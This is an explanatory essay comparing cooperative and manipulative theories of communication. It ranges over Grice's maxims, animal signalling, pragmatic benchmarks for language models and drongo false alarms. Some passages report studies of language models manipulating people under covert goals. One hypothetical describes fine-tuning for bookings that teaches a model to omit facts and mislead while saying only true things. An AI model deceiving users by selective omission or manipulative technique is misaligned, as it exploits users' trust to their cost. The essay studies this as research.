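# Cooperative and manipulative theories of communication, and what language models inherit from human text

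## Two theories of what communication is for

Theories of communication disagree about its purpose. The British philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a joint activity in which speakers try to contribute what the exchange needs and listeners rely on them to do so. Some biologists who study animal signals have instead described communication as a way for one animal to change another's behaviour to its own advantage. Both accounts are relevant to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because these models learn from huge collections of text by people who inform and advise one another but also advertise, flatter and lie.

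A single remark can fit either theory, or both at once. Suppose a couple viewing a flat asks what the street is like, and the owner answers, "The neighbourhood is quiet." On the cooperative reading, the owner and the couple are for the moment both trying to find out whether the flat would suit, and the owner has contributed a relevant fact. On the manipulative reading, the owner has said something that raises the chance of an offer, and its truth matters only as far as it affects the sale. It may matter a good deal, since the couple can come back at midnight and listen.

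### The cooperative principle

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, observed that people do not normally exchange disconnected remarks. They recognise a common purpose, or at least a direction that both sides accept, and at each stage some remarks would be out of place. Under the resulting expectation, which he called the cooperative principle, speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose requires at each stage. He placed four groups of more specific expectations, the maxims, under this principle.

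- Quantity: be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative than that.
- Quality: try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly.

Grice thought some maxims mattered more than others. He doubted whether the maxim against saying too much was needed, and he noted that people criticise a long-winded speaker more mildly than one who says something he believes to be false. He also found the same expectations outside conversation. Someone who needs four screws while mending a car expects a helper to hand over four, and someone who needs sugar for a cake does not expect to be handed salt.

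The maxims let people convey more than they say. In one of Grice's examples, a driver standing beside a stopped car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and she replies that there is a garage round the corner. She has not said that the garage is open, but her reply would be irrelevant if she thought it was shut, so the driver takes her to mean that it is open, or at least may be. Grice called something conveyed in this way an implicature.

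Grice was describing what listeners presume when they have no sign to the contrary, not claiming that people are kind or truthful. The cooperation he had in mind requires only a common immediate aim. Two people may mend a car together while each plans to drive off and leave the other stranded. He also allowed that a speaker may break a maxim quietly and that such a speaker is liable to mislead. If the passer-by knew that the garage had closed for the night, her remark would be true, but the driver would walk there for nothing because he presumed that she was cooperating.

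Grice held that people talk to influence or direct what others do, as well as to exchange information. He had worded his maxims as if exchanging information were the purpose of talk, and he called this too narrow. A sales conversation can therefore fall under the cooperative principle.

Grice gave two reasons for listeners to presume that speakers follow the maxims. The first, which he called dull but adequate, was that people do follow them, having learned to as children, and that telling the truth is easier than inventing lies. He wanted a stronger reason, and proposed that anyone who cares about giving and receiving information, or about influencing others and being influenced, has an interest in conversations that are worth having only if people roughly follow the maxims. He was not certain that he could establish this. Even if he could, an interest in conversation as a general practice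 does not give the flat's owner a reason to mention the nightclub on the corner.

### Signals as manipulation

Biologists faced a similar difficulty. *Honest Signaling* (Hurd, 2010) recounts that classical researchers of animal behaviour assumed that signals convey the sender's state and that sender and receiver both benefit. This assumption came to look doubtful in the 1970s, when biologists began to explain behaviour by its effects on an individual's own genes, because a weak animal that honestly signals its weakness invites attack.

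In 1978, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs defined communication as an actor influencing another animal's sense organs "so that the reactor's behavior changes to the advantage of the actor" (quoted in Oesch, 2016, *Deception as a Derived Function of Language*). The definition does not mention information or require intent, falsehood or harm to the reactor. This biological sense of manipulation is therefore much wider than the ethical sense, which is influence that works by bypassing reason, inducing a faulty mental state or applying pressure. A true warning that saves both animals would count as manipulation in the biological sense, provided the caller gains from the other's response. Oesch nonetheless thinks Dawkins and Krebs mainly had adversarial relationships in mind.

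The 1978 account overlooked natural selection on receivers. *Communication*, an encyclopedia entry on animal signals by Billings and Blumstein (2019), points out that animals that lose, on average, by responding to a signal will leave fewer descendants than animals that ignore it. Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, therefore gave the receiver an active part, which they called mind-reading. By this they meant only that an animal uses tell-tale signs to predict what another will do. Noble (1999) illustrates the idea with dogs in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*. A dog that sees an opponent's bared teeth can predict an attack and escape injury by fleeing. Once dogs react this way, a dog with neither the strength nor the inclination to fight can bare its teeth and get the same retreat. In Krebs and Dawkins's words, the receiver's attentiveness gives the manipulator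 "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system". Similarly, the passer-by in Grice's example can mislead the driver by leaving something out only because the driver draws inferences from her reply.

Krebs and Dawkins made two predictions from this. Where the interests of sender and receiver conflict, receivers should evolve "sales resistance", and senders should evolve stronger signals to overcome it. This arms race leads to exaggerated displays that take more effort, as when the dog adds growling, bristling and staring to its bared teeth. Where interests coincide, receivers are eager to respond, so selection should favour "conspiratorial whispers", signals that are as quiet and take as little effort as possible while remaining detectable. Bees that direct their hive-mates to nectar have this kind of shared interest.

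The argument was influential, but Noble found that nobody had modelled it formally, and did so with a small game. A state of the world, such as the presence of food, is high or low with equal probability, and only the signaller can observe it. The signaller may send a signal at cost c. The receiver observes only whether a signal came, and may respond at cost C. If the state is high and the receiver responds, the signaller gains b and the receiver gains B. *Co-operative and competitive signalling*, a longer treatment of the same game, shows that honest signalling and trusting response are stable, meaning that no rival strategy can spread, when b > c > 0 and B > C > 0. Each party's gain must therefore exceed its cost. When their interests conflict, stable communication does not appear however costly signals are, so there is no arms race to observe. In a richer simulation, where signal strength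 could vary continuously, signals did become less costly as the two parties' interests aligned more clearly. Noble concluded that the results support a modified version of the theory.

Among real animals, how far two animals' interests conflict overall is at best a rough guide to the signals they will use. Hurd notes that poisonous animals advertise themselves with conspicuous signals, although they have little conflict with their predators, since both do better if the predator stays away. Aggressive encounters, where one would expect the signals that are hardest to produce, seem especially likely to involve easy ones whose meaning rests on convention. One reason may be that, although each opponent wants to win, both want to avoid an injurious fight.

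Human speech doesn't fit either prediction neatly. Knight (1998), in *Ritual/Speech Coevolution*, observes that speech resembles a conspiratorial whisper because it takes little effort, is quiet, and requires a lot of work from the listener. But people also talk to rivals and strangers, and only convention ties a word to its meaning, so a false sentence takes no more effort to say than a true one. The owner of the flat can say "quiet" just as easily whether or not there is a nightclub. Knight infers that speech must have depended on an unusual degree of trust from the beginning, and regards that trust as what an evolutionary account has to explain.

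Sperber (2001), in *An Evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation*, takes a position between the two theories that seems the most defensible for human talk. Communication can persist only if it benefits both speakers and listeners in the long run, but their interests need only overlap. Listeners benefit from believing what is true, while speakers benefit when listeners believe something that has useful effects for the speaker. The truth often does this best, but not always. Sperber concludes that some misinformation comes from communication working normally, and that listeners do best to adjust their trust to the speaker, the situation and the topic.

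### How a language model is made

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, a program with billions of adjustable numbers receives stretches of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Training changes the numbers to raise the probability of whatever actually came next. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(next word | preceding words) over the whole collection. After "The neighbourhood is", a well-trained model will give "quiet" a higher probability if the preceding lines read like a property listing than if they read like a tenant's complaint. This stage rewards only accurate prediction, so truth and helpfulness count only to the extent that they make the text easier to predict.

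The result is a base model, which continues text. Given the first lines of an advertisement or a physics textbook, it produces more of the same. It has no settled role as an assistant, though a suitable opening can make it continue as one.

The second stage, fine-tuning (also called post-training), covers all the later training that shapes how the model behaves. Developers commonly train the model to imitate examples of good answers. They also use preference training, which rewards outputs that people prefer. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers also use fine-tuning to add skills. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific review, reports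 that improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage. Most people have only used fine-tuned models. An experiment on a finished chatbot therefore measures the joint effect of both stages, and researchers need to compare it with the base model to tell what came from the first stage's text.

### Four questions that are easy to run together

Four questions are easy to confuse: why communication evolved, what human text contains, what a model can do, and what a model does by default, when nobody has told it to be honest, persuasive or deceptive. One argument merges them by claiming that communication evolved for manipulation, so human text must be manipulative, and a model trained on it will manipulate its users. Replacing "manipulation" with "cooperation" gives an equally plausible argument with the same flaw.

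The evolutionary question is which effects of signalling helped ancestors to reproduce, and answering it tells us little about what people have written. Even if every utterance in history had served its speaker's interests, as the 1978 definition requires, the written record could still consist entirely of true and useful statements, because honest help often benefits the helper. Oesch argues for the opposite starting point, that language evolved mainly for social bonding and acquired deception as a secondary use. Even if that is true, people could still fill the web with advertising. A training collection also depends on who writes, what they publish and what developers filter out, and none of these follows from the origin of speech.

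The contents of the text do not settle what a model can do, either. If one word in a thousand of a trillion-word collection came from manipulative writing, the model would still have a billion words of it to learn from. A simplified formula helps here. Treat the collection as a mixture of registers, that is, kinds of text such as news, instructions and sales copy:

P(text) = Σ P(register) × P(text | register)

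A model can learn how common a register is and how people write or speak in it. It can learn to imitate even a rare register well. A model might predict a dishonest salesman's patter perfectly and still answer an ordinary question about a street like a guidebook, because the question resembles the openings of guidebook pages. Fine-tuning can then change which register the model uses and teach it things that the original training text never contained.

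Experiments on finished models support the distinction between ability and habit, with some qualifications. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies in which 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or, in a control group, read information cards. The researchers gave the model a covert goal in two conditions. In one they told it to use specific manipulative techniques, and in the other they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. They counted how often the model used manipulative techniques and separately measured how far participants changed their beliefs and behaviour. The frequency of the techniques did not consistently predict the size of the changes. Neither condition tested the model's default behaviour,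 because even in the second it had instructions to argue for one side.

*CogManip* (2026) compares thirteen models on manipulative behaviour in longer conversations. Four of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2, averaged above 30 on its manipulation score and differed significantly from the other nine. These four also ranked high on a public leaderboard of general ability, but GPT-5.4 ranked above three of them and was not in the group. *CogManip* suggests that post-training, safety constraints or the design of the training objective may explain why such a capable model scored lower. This is plausible, but GPT-5.4 is only one exception, and the finished models differ in their data and much else besides fine-tuning, so the comparison cannot show which of these was responsible.

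Conversely, a model can mislead people without having learned to do so from its text. For example, a company might take a base model trained only on honest guidebooks, fine-tune it to answer questions about flats, and reward it for every viewing a customer books. Some of the model's answers mention the nightclub on the corner and others leave it out. Customers who don't hear about the nightclub book more viewings, so training raises the probability of answers that omit it. Every sentence in those answers may still be true, but customers conclude that there is no nightclub because they assume an answer about noise would mention one.

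## Working out what a cooperative speaker means

A woman walks into a café with a colleague and tells him that her brother is "the one with glasses". Two people are sitting there, one wearing glasses and the other wearing glasses and a hat. The description fits both, but the colleague will probably assume she means the one without a hat, because she could have mentioned the hat if she had meant the other. He has worked out an implicature, much as Grice's stranded driver did when he inferred that the garage was open. This case is simple enough that we can calculate how strong the implicature should be.

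In a reference game, a speaker uses a few words to pick out one thing from a set, and a listener has to find it. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, proposed a probabilistic account of how listeners do this, which grew into the rational speech act model. Their account replaces Grice's separate maxims with one assumption, that speakers tend to choose the words most likely to lead a listener to the right thing.

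### Calculating the implicature

Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe the model as a listener who reasons about a speaker, who in turn reasons about a simpler, literal-minded listener. For the café it comes to three formulas:

1. Literal listener: P_lit(person | word) ∝ P(person) if the word is true of that person, and 0 if it is false.
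2. Speaker: P_S(word | person) ∝ P_lit(person | word)^α
3. Listener: P_L(person | word) ∝ P_S(word | person) × P(person)

The sign ∝ means the values are scaled to add up to 1. P(person) is the chance, before anyone speaks, that the speaker has that person in mind. The speaker's rationality, α, sets how strongly she prefers the more informative word. Suppose both people are equally likely to be the brother, α is 1, and the woman can say only "glasses" or "hat".

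The literal listener assumes only that the word is true. "Hat" fits only one person, so the listener gives that person probability 1. "Glasses" fits both, so each gets 1/2.

The speaker weights each word by the probability that the literal listener would give to the right person after hearing it. If her brother is the one without a hat, "hat" would be false, so she always says "glasses". If he is the one with a hat, "hat" has a weight of 1 and "glasses" a weight of 1/2. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights give a probability of 2/3 that she says "hat" and 1/3 that she says "glasses".

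The colleague reasons backwards from the word he heard to the person the woman meant. She would certainly have said "glasses" if she meant the first person, but only a third of the time if she meant the second. He therefore assigns the first person a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4.

| Person | Literal listener's belief after "glasses" | Chance that the speaker says "glasses" for this person | Listener's belief after "glasses" |
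|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses only | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Glasses and hat | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

A more rational speaker makes the implicature stronger. The colleague's belief that the woman means the first person rises to 5/6 with α at 2, and to about 0.94 with α at 4. Even if she picked at random among the true words, he would still favour the first person by 2/3 to 1/3, because she could have said "hat" for the other person and didn't.

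### How well the model predicts people

The original experiment used sets of simple objects that differed in two features, such as colour and shape. Frank and Goodman recruited 745 people online and divided them into three groups. The first group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. The second group bet on which object a speaker meant by a word such as "blue". The third group bet on which object a speaker meant by a word they did not know, and their bets measured how much each object stood out without help from the word's meaning.

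The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the average bets about speakers and at 0.99 with those about listeners. Some of this fit comes from easy predictions, such as that nobody will bet that "blue" refers to a green object. When Frank and Goodman removed the predictions of 0 and 100 per cent, the correlation for listeners was still 0.87. The listeners' bets could not be explained just by how much the objects stood out, which correlated with the bets at only 0.19.

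Later experiments varied what the speaker knew. People who hear that some of the letters had cheques inside usually infer that not all of them did, but this makes sense only if the speaker has opened all the letters. Goodman and Frank report that a version of the model that accounts for the speaker's knowledge predicted how listeners' judgements changed. They also report that most people did no better than chance when a game required further layers of reasoning about what the other person was thinking, though one study found deeper reasoning in about 15 per cent of participants. Real speakers also use more words than the model's speaker, and often say "glasses and no hat". Goodman and Frank therefore treat the model mainly as an account of what listeners assume, perhaps optimistically, about speakers.

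*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that the games' language has no syntax and only a handful of words, which makes it radically different from even the simplest human conversation. This is a serious objection to treating the model as a complete theory. In a reference game the experimenter supplies the alternatives, but a couple viewing a flat has no list of what its owner could have said instead of "quiet". The small game is still useful for seeing exactly what an implicature depends on.

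### When the speaker may not be cooperating

The colleague's 3/4 depends on the woman wanting him to find her brother. Suppose that she is cooperative with probability c, and that otherwise she says "glasses" whoever she means. If her brother is the one without a hat, she says "glasses" either way. If he is the one with a hat, she says it with probability c × 1/3 + (1 − c), which simplifies to 1 − 2c/3. The colleague's belief in the first person is then

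1 / (2 − 2c/3)

This is 0.75 when he is sure she is cooperative (c = 1), 0.60 when he thinks it as likely as not (c = 0.5), and 0.50 when he is sure she is not (c = 0). The literal meaning of "glasses" is the same in all three cases, but the implicature weakens as he trusts her less, and disappears when he doesn't trust her at all.

The colleague can also learn about the woman from her remark. In an extension of the model that Goodman and Frank describe, the listener infers what the speaker means and what kind of speaker she is at the same time. A cooperative speaker would say "glasses" two-thirds of the time on average, and an uncooperative one would say it every time. If the colleague first thought the woman was as likely to be cooperative as not, hearing "glasses" should lower his probability that she is cooperative from 0.5 to 0.4.

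Experiments with human listeners show a similar loss. They test the contrastive inference, in which someone who hears "the tall cup" tends to expect a shorter cup nearby, because otherwise the speaker would not have needed the adjective. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes a study in which listeners heard one of two speakers. The experimenters gave one speaker no special introduction and described the other as having an impairment that causes language and social problems. The second speaker also named objects wrongly and added needless detail. Listeners drew the usual inference from the first speaker but showed no sign of it with the second. In another study, listeners also showed no sign of it when they heard the speaker make such mistakes but were given no description. These speakers were unreliable rather than hostile, but the formula gives the same result for both, because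 it depends only on whether what the speaker means affects the choice of words.

### What models learn from predicting text

Researchers test language models on implicature with short stories and questions. In an item from *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026), Betsy has watched a mutual friend, Alex, perform in a talent show. When asked how the performance was, she replies, "Alex sang a song." The expected answer is that she found it dull, because, as with the hat, a cooperative speaker who had something better to say would have said it.

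Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 22 models in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* to find out which stage of training teaches this inference. The comparison covered three stages: base models, models then trained to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and models that had also gone through preference training. Each of the 1,300 items gave a short situation and two replies with much the same content. In one example, a man is asked whether he is going to the gym on a Friday. He could reply that he has been slacking off and needs to catch up, or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model had to explain what the speaker intended by one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other. Another model, GPT-4.1, then scored the explanation out of 10 against a reference answer.

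Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored around 6, which indicates a partial grasp of the speaker's intention. Average scores rose after imitation training and again after preference training, generally reaching 8 or higher. In one item, a guest arrives two hours late for dinner and answers the host's sarcasm with a joke about being fashionably late. The base version of OLMo-2 7B, an openly published model, identified the light tone but interpreted the joke as gratitude, and GPT-4.1 gave its answer a 5.

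Using a model as judge limits what these scores can show. GPT-4o, made by the same company as the judge, drafted the replies and the reference explanations, and three of the researchers checked them, keeping 650 of 1,298 situations. An explanation could therefore earn points for resembling GPT-4o's explanations, and fine-tuning teaches models to write in a similar style. When Yu and colleagues had two trained people rate a sample of 150 explanations, the human and model scores correlated at about 0.85 for the first two stages but at 0.65 for the preference-trained models. The judge also did not always favour the later stage in direct comparisons. With the largest OLMo-2 model, it preferred the base version's explanation to the imitation-trained version's in 57 per cent of cases.

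In a simpler test, the model decides whether an indirect reply means yes or no, so it doesn't have to write a good explanation and no judge is needed. Guessing would get about half the answers right. When Laura Ruis and colleagues used the test in 2023, the base version of GPT-3 got 58 per cent. Yu and colleagues repeated it on newer base models, and the three sizes of OLMo-2 got between 70 and 76 per cent. Compared with the explanation scores, these results are better evidence that models learn a good part of the inference from predicting text alone.

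Fine-tuning can also weaken an inference that the base model already makes. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the inference from "some" to "not all" by asking models whether someone who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. The base version of OLMo-3 said yes in 76 per cent of cases. After training on written-out reasoning, this fell to 40 per cent, although the model improved at interpreting indirect replies, from 67 to 77 per cent. In Tülu-3, another model family, the rate of yes answers fell from 46 to 14 per cent after preference training. In a Qwen model trained on another model's reasoning, it rose from 41 to 86 per cent. The effect therefore depends on the training and on the kind of implicature.

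Letting a finished model reason before it answers has a similar effect. In 30 of the 40 open models that Kou and colleagues tested, reasoning led to a more literal reading of "some", "or" or both. GPT-5 also became more literal, by about 20 percentage points on each word. To see when this happens, they stopped Qwen3-8B at different points in its reasoning and made it answer. The share of "not all" answers rose from 36 per cent at the start to 52 per cent early on, then fell to 1 per cent by the end. "Some" is logically compatible with "all", so the literal reading isn't an outright mistake, but an assistant that reads "some of the tests failed" this way misses what most speakers would mean.

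### Newer models and harder conversations

Some newer models do as well as people on multiple-choice tests. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight fine-tuned models in English and Mandarin. The hardest items came from television comedies, and ten native speakers of each language answered them too. When an English remark broke one of Grice's maxims, Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the right interpretation 87 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for people. It also did better than people on irony and humour in both languages, but scored one point lower on the Mandarin maxim items. Most of the other models scored lower than people. Taken together, the eight models' errors were more often literal interpretations than people's errors were.

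Other tests show larger gaps between models and people. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) tested both on conversational implicatures. On examples researchers constructed, the best model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 0.81 and people scored 0.91. On naturally occurring examples, the best model scored 0.60, people scored 0.78, and every other model did worse than random guessing. *DRInQ* (2026), which varies the context around a remark, reports scores of 89 per cent for people and around 60 per cent for most of its twelve models. Several of those models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are now old.

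High scores need checking as well. Two models in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates* got every "some but not all" item right even when the researchers removed the sentence meant to carry the implicature. The models could evidently guess the answer from what is usually true, so a high score on these items cannot show that a model has reasoned about a speaker.

### Partners who know different things

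In the tests so far, the model reads a conversation without taking part in it. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) had models talk to one another to complete a shared task. Three "directors" each saw a different side of a target structure made of toy blocks. A "builder", which could not see the target, had 20 turns to reproduce it from their instructions. The builder could use a tool that tried out the directors' suggestions and estimated how far each would advance the work. Many games began with part of the structure already in place, so the researchers measured how much the share of correctly placed blocks rose from its starting level.

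| Condition | GPT-4.1-mini in every role | GPT-5.4-mini in every role |
|---|---|---|
| One builder that sees all three views, no directors | +62.4 points | +63.5 points |
| Directors and builder who all see every view | +10.1 | +16.1 |
| Each view private to one director | +5.8 | +6.5 |
| Private views, builder without the tool | +1.4 | +3.6 |

Most of the drop appears as soon as the models have to work through instructions, even when no information is private. Part of this drop may arise because the lone builder also received, at every step, a list of three legal moves based on the real target. Making the views private lowered progress further, though for GPT-4.1-mini this second drop is within the margin of error. It is clearer for GPT-5.4-mini. A newer model of similar size, GPT-5.6-Luna, gained only 12.8 points when everyone could see everything, so the difficulty is not confined to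 the older models. These are all small models, and larger ones may coordinate better.

VanderHoeven and colleagues also told some builders to consider how well each instruction met Grice's maxims. When GPT-4.1-mini played every role and the tool was available, this raised progress from 5.8 to 8.7 points, a result at the edge of statistical significance. It did not help when the tool was unavailable. The tool's benefit is hard to interpret because its estimates gave builders feedback about a target they could not see.

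Instructions that gave the wrong colour, size or layer (a failure of Quality) did the most harm, followed by instructions about a wall that was already complete (Relation). Long messages caused the weaker builder some trouble, and giving two instructions at once made almost no difference. This order roughly fits Grice's remark that people mind long-windedness less than falsehood. A capable listener can pick out the useful part of a rambling message but not recover a fact that the message gets wrong. The effects were small, though, and the measure of accuracy again depended on a model acting as judge. For one set of fine-tuned directors, GPT-4.1-mini rated 90 per cent of the statements about layers as correct, while GPT-5.4-mini rated only 49 per cent correct.

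### What a deceiver has to understand

A speaker who wants to mislead has to predict the listener's reasoning, just as a helpful speaker does. Suppose the woman's brother is the one in the hat, and she doesn't want her colleague to find him. She can truthfully say that he is the one with glasses. A listener who took her literally would think either person equally likely, but a trusting colleague gives the wrong person a probability of 3/4. Only her goal changes in the model, and she now prefers the word that leads her colleague to give the right person less probability.

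If she avoids outright lies, she will also say "glasses" when she means the brother without a hat, because it is the only true word for him. She then behaves like the uncooperative speaker in the formula, who says "glasses" whichever brother she means. A colleague who knows this returns to a probability of 1/2, so her true but misleading description doesn't mislead him.

Human text contains both cooperative and manipulative speakers, and the reactions of people who believed them. A model that predicts such text well has to anticipate what a listener will infer, whether the speaker is helping or misleading them. Some models can already recognise attempts to mislead. When Cao and colleagues asked whether a character was trying to mislead someone, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered correctly every time in English and 95 per cent of the time in Mandarin. A model could use the same knowledge to warn a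 user about a misleading remark or to write one.

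## False alarm calls in the fork-tailed drongo

The fork-tailed drongo is a common bird of southern and eastern Africa. It catches insects, but it also follows animals that dig larger prey out of the ground, such as meerkats and pied babblers (a ground-feeding bird). When a drongo sees a hawk or a mongoose, it gives an alarm call, and the animals below run for cover. It also sometimes calls when there is no predator, then takes the food the animals leave behind. Biologists have counted both kinds of alarm and played recordings of them to the victims, so the drongo is a good case for studying how manipulation can survive when receivers are free to ignore it.

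### Stealing food with an alarm

The biologist Tom Flower spent eleven months in the Kalahari Desert following 50 wild drongos with coloured leg rings, and published a study of these thefts in 2011. National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk* gives his main figures. The drongos spent about a quarter of their time following babblers and about 1 per cent following meerkats. Stolen food made up around a quarter of their calories, and half the thefts involved a false alarm. False alarms were about three times as common as true ones.

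Flower found no difference in sound between true and false alarms. When he played recordings to meerkats and babblers, they were as likely to abandon their food for a false alarm as for a true one, but did not abandon it for other drongo calls. This counts against the suggestion that the drongo is only calling aggressively at its victim.

Drongos can also steal by attacking. According to Flower's doctoral thesis, *Food theft by deceptive alarm calls in the fork-tailed drongo*, they use false alarms to steal small items that are not worth a fight, and to steal from larger species that are more likely to defend their food. Theft helps them most in the morning and on cold days, when they catch less food themselves.

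In *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014) studied how drongos keep false alarms effective despite repeated use. They watched 64 drongos for 847.5 hours and saw 688 attempts at theft. Stolen food made up 23 per cent of this population's diet by weight. The false alarms included 51 types of call, six of them the drongos' own and 45 imitations of other species. A single bird used between 9 and 32 types. Drongos gave only imitations in 42 per cent of false alarms and combined them with their own calls in another 27 per cent.

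In the first of two experiments, Flower and colleagues gave 20 babblers a piece of food and played each of them four drongo calls, 20 minutes apart. The calls were a territorial call, the drongo's own alarm, an imitation of a starling's alarm, and an imitation of the babblers' own alarm. The researchers timed how long each babbler took to go back to its food. All three alarms delayed the babblers longer than the territorial call did, and the imitations delayed them longer than the drongo's own alarm. But the imitation of a babbler worked no better than the imitation of a starling. This is puzzling, because drongos that can imitate a particular species do so more often when stealing from that species. Flower and colleagues suggest that matching the victim may be a rule of thumb that works on average, since how well any one call works probably depends on how often the victim has heard it recently.

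The second experiment tested repetition. Each of 22 babblers heard three alarms, again 20 minutes apart. They went back to their food sooner after the third alarm if all three were the same, but stayed away as long as before if the third was different. This was true whether the change was from the drongo's own alarm to the starling imitation or the reverse, so the babblers were not simply reacting to a more frightening sound.

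When wild drongos tried again to rob the same target, they changed their call in about 74 per cent of 151 cases. They were more likely to change it after a failure, and those that changed after a failure were more likely to get the food. The Conversation's *Cunning drongo cries wolf in the 'language' of other species* puts that improvement at nearly 50 per cent. The statistical evidence for these two field results is modest (p = 0.039 and p = 0.045). The drongos also chose when to switch, and may have done so when the theft was easier anyway. The playback experiment is better evidence that switching works, because the researchers chose the calls.

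### Why the victims keep fleeing

A babbler that flees loses its meal. One that stays keeps the meal but may be caught if the alarm is true. It should therefore flee when

p × C > M

where p is the chance that the alarm is true, C is the cost of being caught and M is the value of the meal. This assumes that a babbler that ignores a true alarm is always caught. Suppose instead that this happens one time in 50, and that being caught costs as much as losing 1,000 meals. Ignoring a true alarm then costs 20 meals on average, and we can use 20 for C and 1 for M. The babbler should flee if p is above 1/20.

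In Flower's 2011 study, there were three false alarms for every true one, so p is 1/4. A babbler that ignored an alarm would lose five meals on average and keep one, so it should flee even though most alarms are false.

The drongo cannot go on adding false alarms for ever. If it gives f false alarms for each true one, then p = 1/(1 + f), and fleeing pays only while

f < C/M − 1

In this example the limit is 19 false alarms for each true one. If a drongo gave 39, p would fall to 1/40, the babbler would do better to stay and eat, and the drongo would gain nothing from its false alarms. This kind of deception therefore depends on alarms being reliable enough to be worth heeding, though most of them can be false if ignoring a true one is dangerous enough.

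Imitation raises the limit if babblers judge each type of call separately, because the drongo then benefits from other species' true alarms as well as its own. Suppose the drongo gives 18 of its 39 false alarms in its own voice and 21 in imitation of a starling, and that real starlings have given four true alarms. The chance that an alarm is true is then 1/19 for the drongo's call and 4/25 for the starling's. Both are above 1/20, so the babbler should flee every time.

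Drongos also use their imitations honestly. Adams (2014), in *Fork-Tailed Drongos (Dicrurus adsimilis) use different types of mimicked alarm calls*, found that they imitate other species' alarms when they meet real predators. They were more likely to imitate alarms for flying predators when they saw one, and mobbing calls, which summon other birds to mob an intruder, when the predator was on the ground.

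Babblers benefit from drongos' routine watch calls as well as from their true alarms. A drongo on watch gives a quiet "twank" every four or five seconds. *Singing for Your Supper* (Radford, Bell and colleagues, 2010) compared babblers' behaviour in the two minutes before and after a drongo began its watch. With the drongo there, babblers looked up less, spread out more, ventured further into the open and caught more food. Recordings of the twank had similar effects on eight groups, though weaker than those of the calls of a babbler on watch. Radford and colleagues suggest that the twank may have begun as manipulation, since babblers that find more food give a drongo more to steal. The babblers' gain may now be large enough to weaken natural selection for defences against theft.

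Drongos also appear to limit the disruption they cause. Bruce Baigrie and Tom Flower of the University of Cape Town studied how drongos interact with sociable weavers, another species they follow. After the weavers fled from a false alarm, the drongos gave their watch calls, which worked as an "all clear" and got the weavers feeding again sooner.

A victim's most promising defence would be to learn who is calling. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, found this defence in Siberian jays, whose neighbours sometimes give false warnings to get at food. Breeding jays fled sooner and stayed away longer when they heard a former member of their own group than when they heard a neighbour or a stranger. A babbler would find this harder with a drongo, because it would have to recognise the same bird from a dozen or more different calls. If it succeeded and ignored that drongo altogether,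 it would also miss the drongo's true warnings.

### Deception without intention

The biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki gave definitions that fit this case in *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (2005). A signal is reliable if some feature of it consistently correlates with something about the signaller or its surroundings, and if receivers benefit from knowing about that thing. Deception occurs when three conditions hold:

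- a receiver registers a signal Y from a signaller;
- the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X;
- X is not the case.

Here Y is an alarm call and X is a predator nearby. The babbler hears the alarm and runs, which would be right if there were a hawk, but there isn't one, and the drongo gets the food. This false alarm is deceptive, but the type of call can still be reliable, because reliability depends on how a call is used over many occasions. If a predator is near at one moment in 500, an alarm that is true a quarter of the time raises the probability of danger from 0.2 per cent to 25 per cent.

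Neither definition mentions what the signaller intends or believes, which is useful because nobody knows what a drongo has in mind. Some researchers treat flexible deception as a sign that an animal understands the mental states of others, and The Conversation suggests that drongos might understand the babblers' experience. Flower and colleagues are more cautious, noting that different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour in different species. A drongo that followed the rule "if the last call failed, try another" would switch calls in much the same way, and would only need to notice whether the babbler ran. It could also learn by example, since Flower saw young drongos follow adults on raids and then make false alarms themselves.

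### Information or influence

Many biologists would say that an alarm carries information about a predator. In *Redefining animal signaling*, Owren, Rendall and Ryan (2010) propose removing information from the definition of a signal and defining signalling by its influence on the animal that perceives it. This develops the idea behind Dawkins and Krebs's 1978 definition.

Owren and colleagues argue in part that biologists rarely explain what they mean by information. Many cite Claude Shannon's mathematical theory, in which information is a statistical relation between events and has nothing to do with meaning, but then write as if information were a substance that one animal packs into a signal and another unpacks. Owren and colleagues also object that a shared code implies a history of cooperation. If one animal has evolved to encode a message and another to decode it, both must have benefited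 at some point, and biologists should show this in each case instead of building it into a definition.

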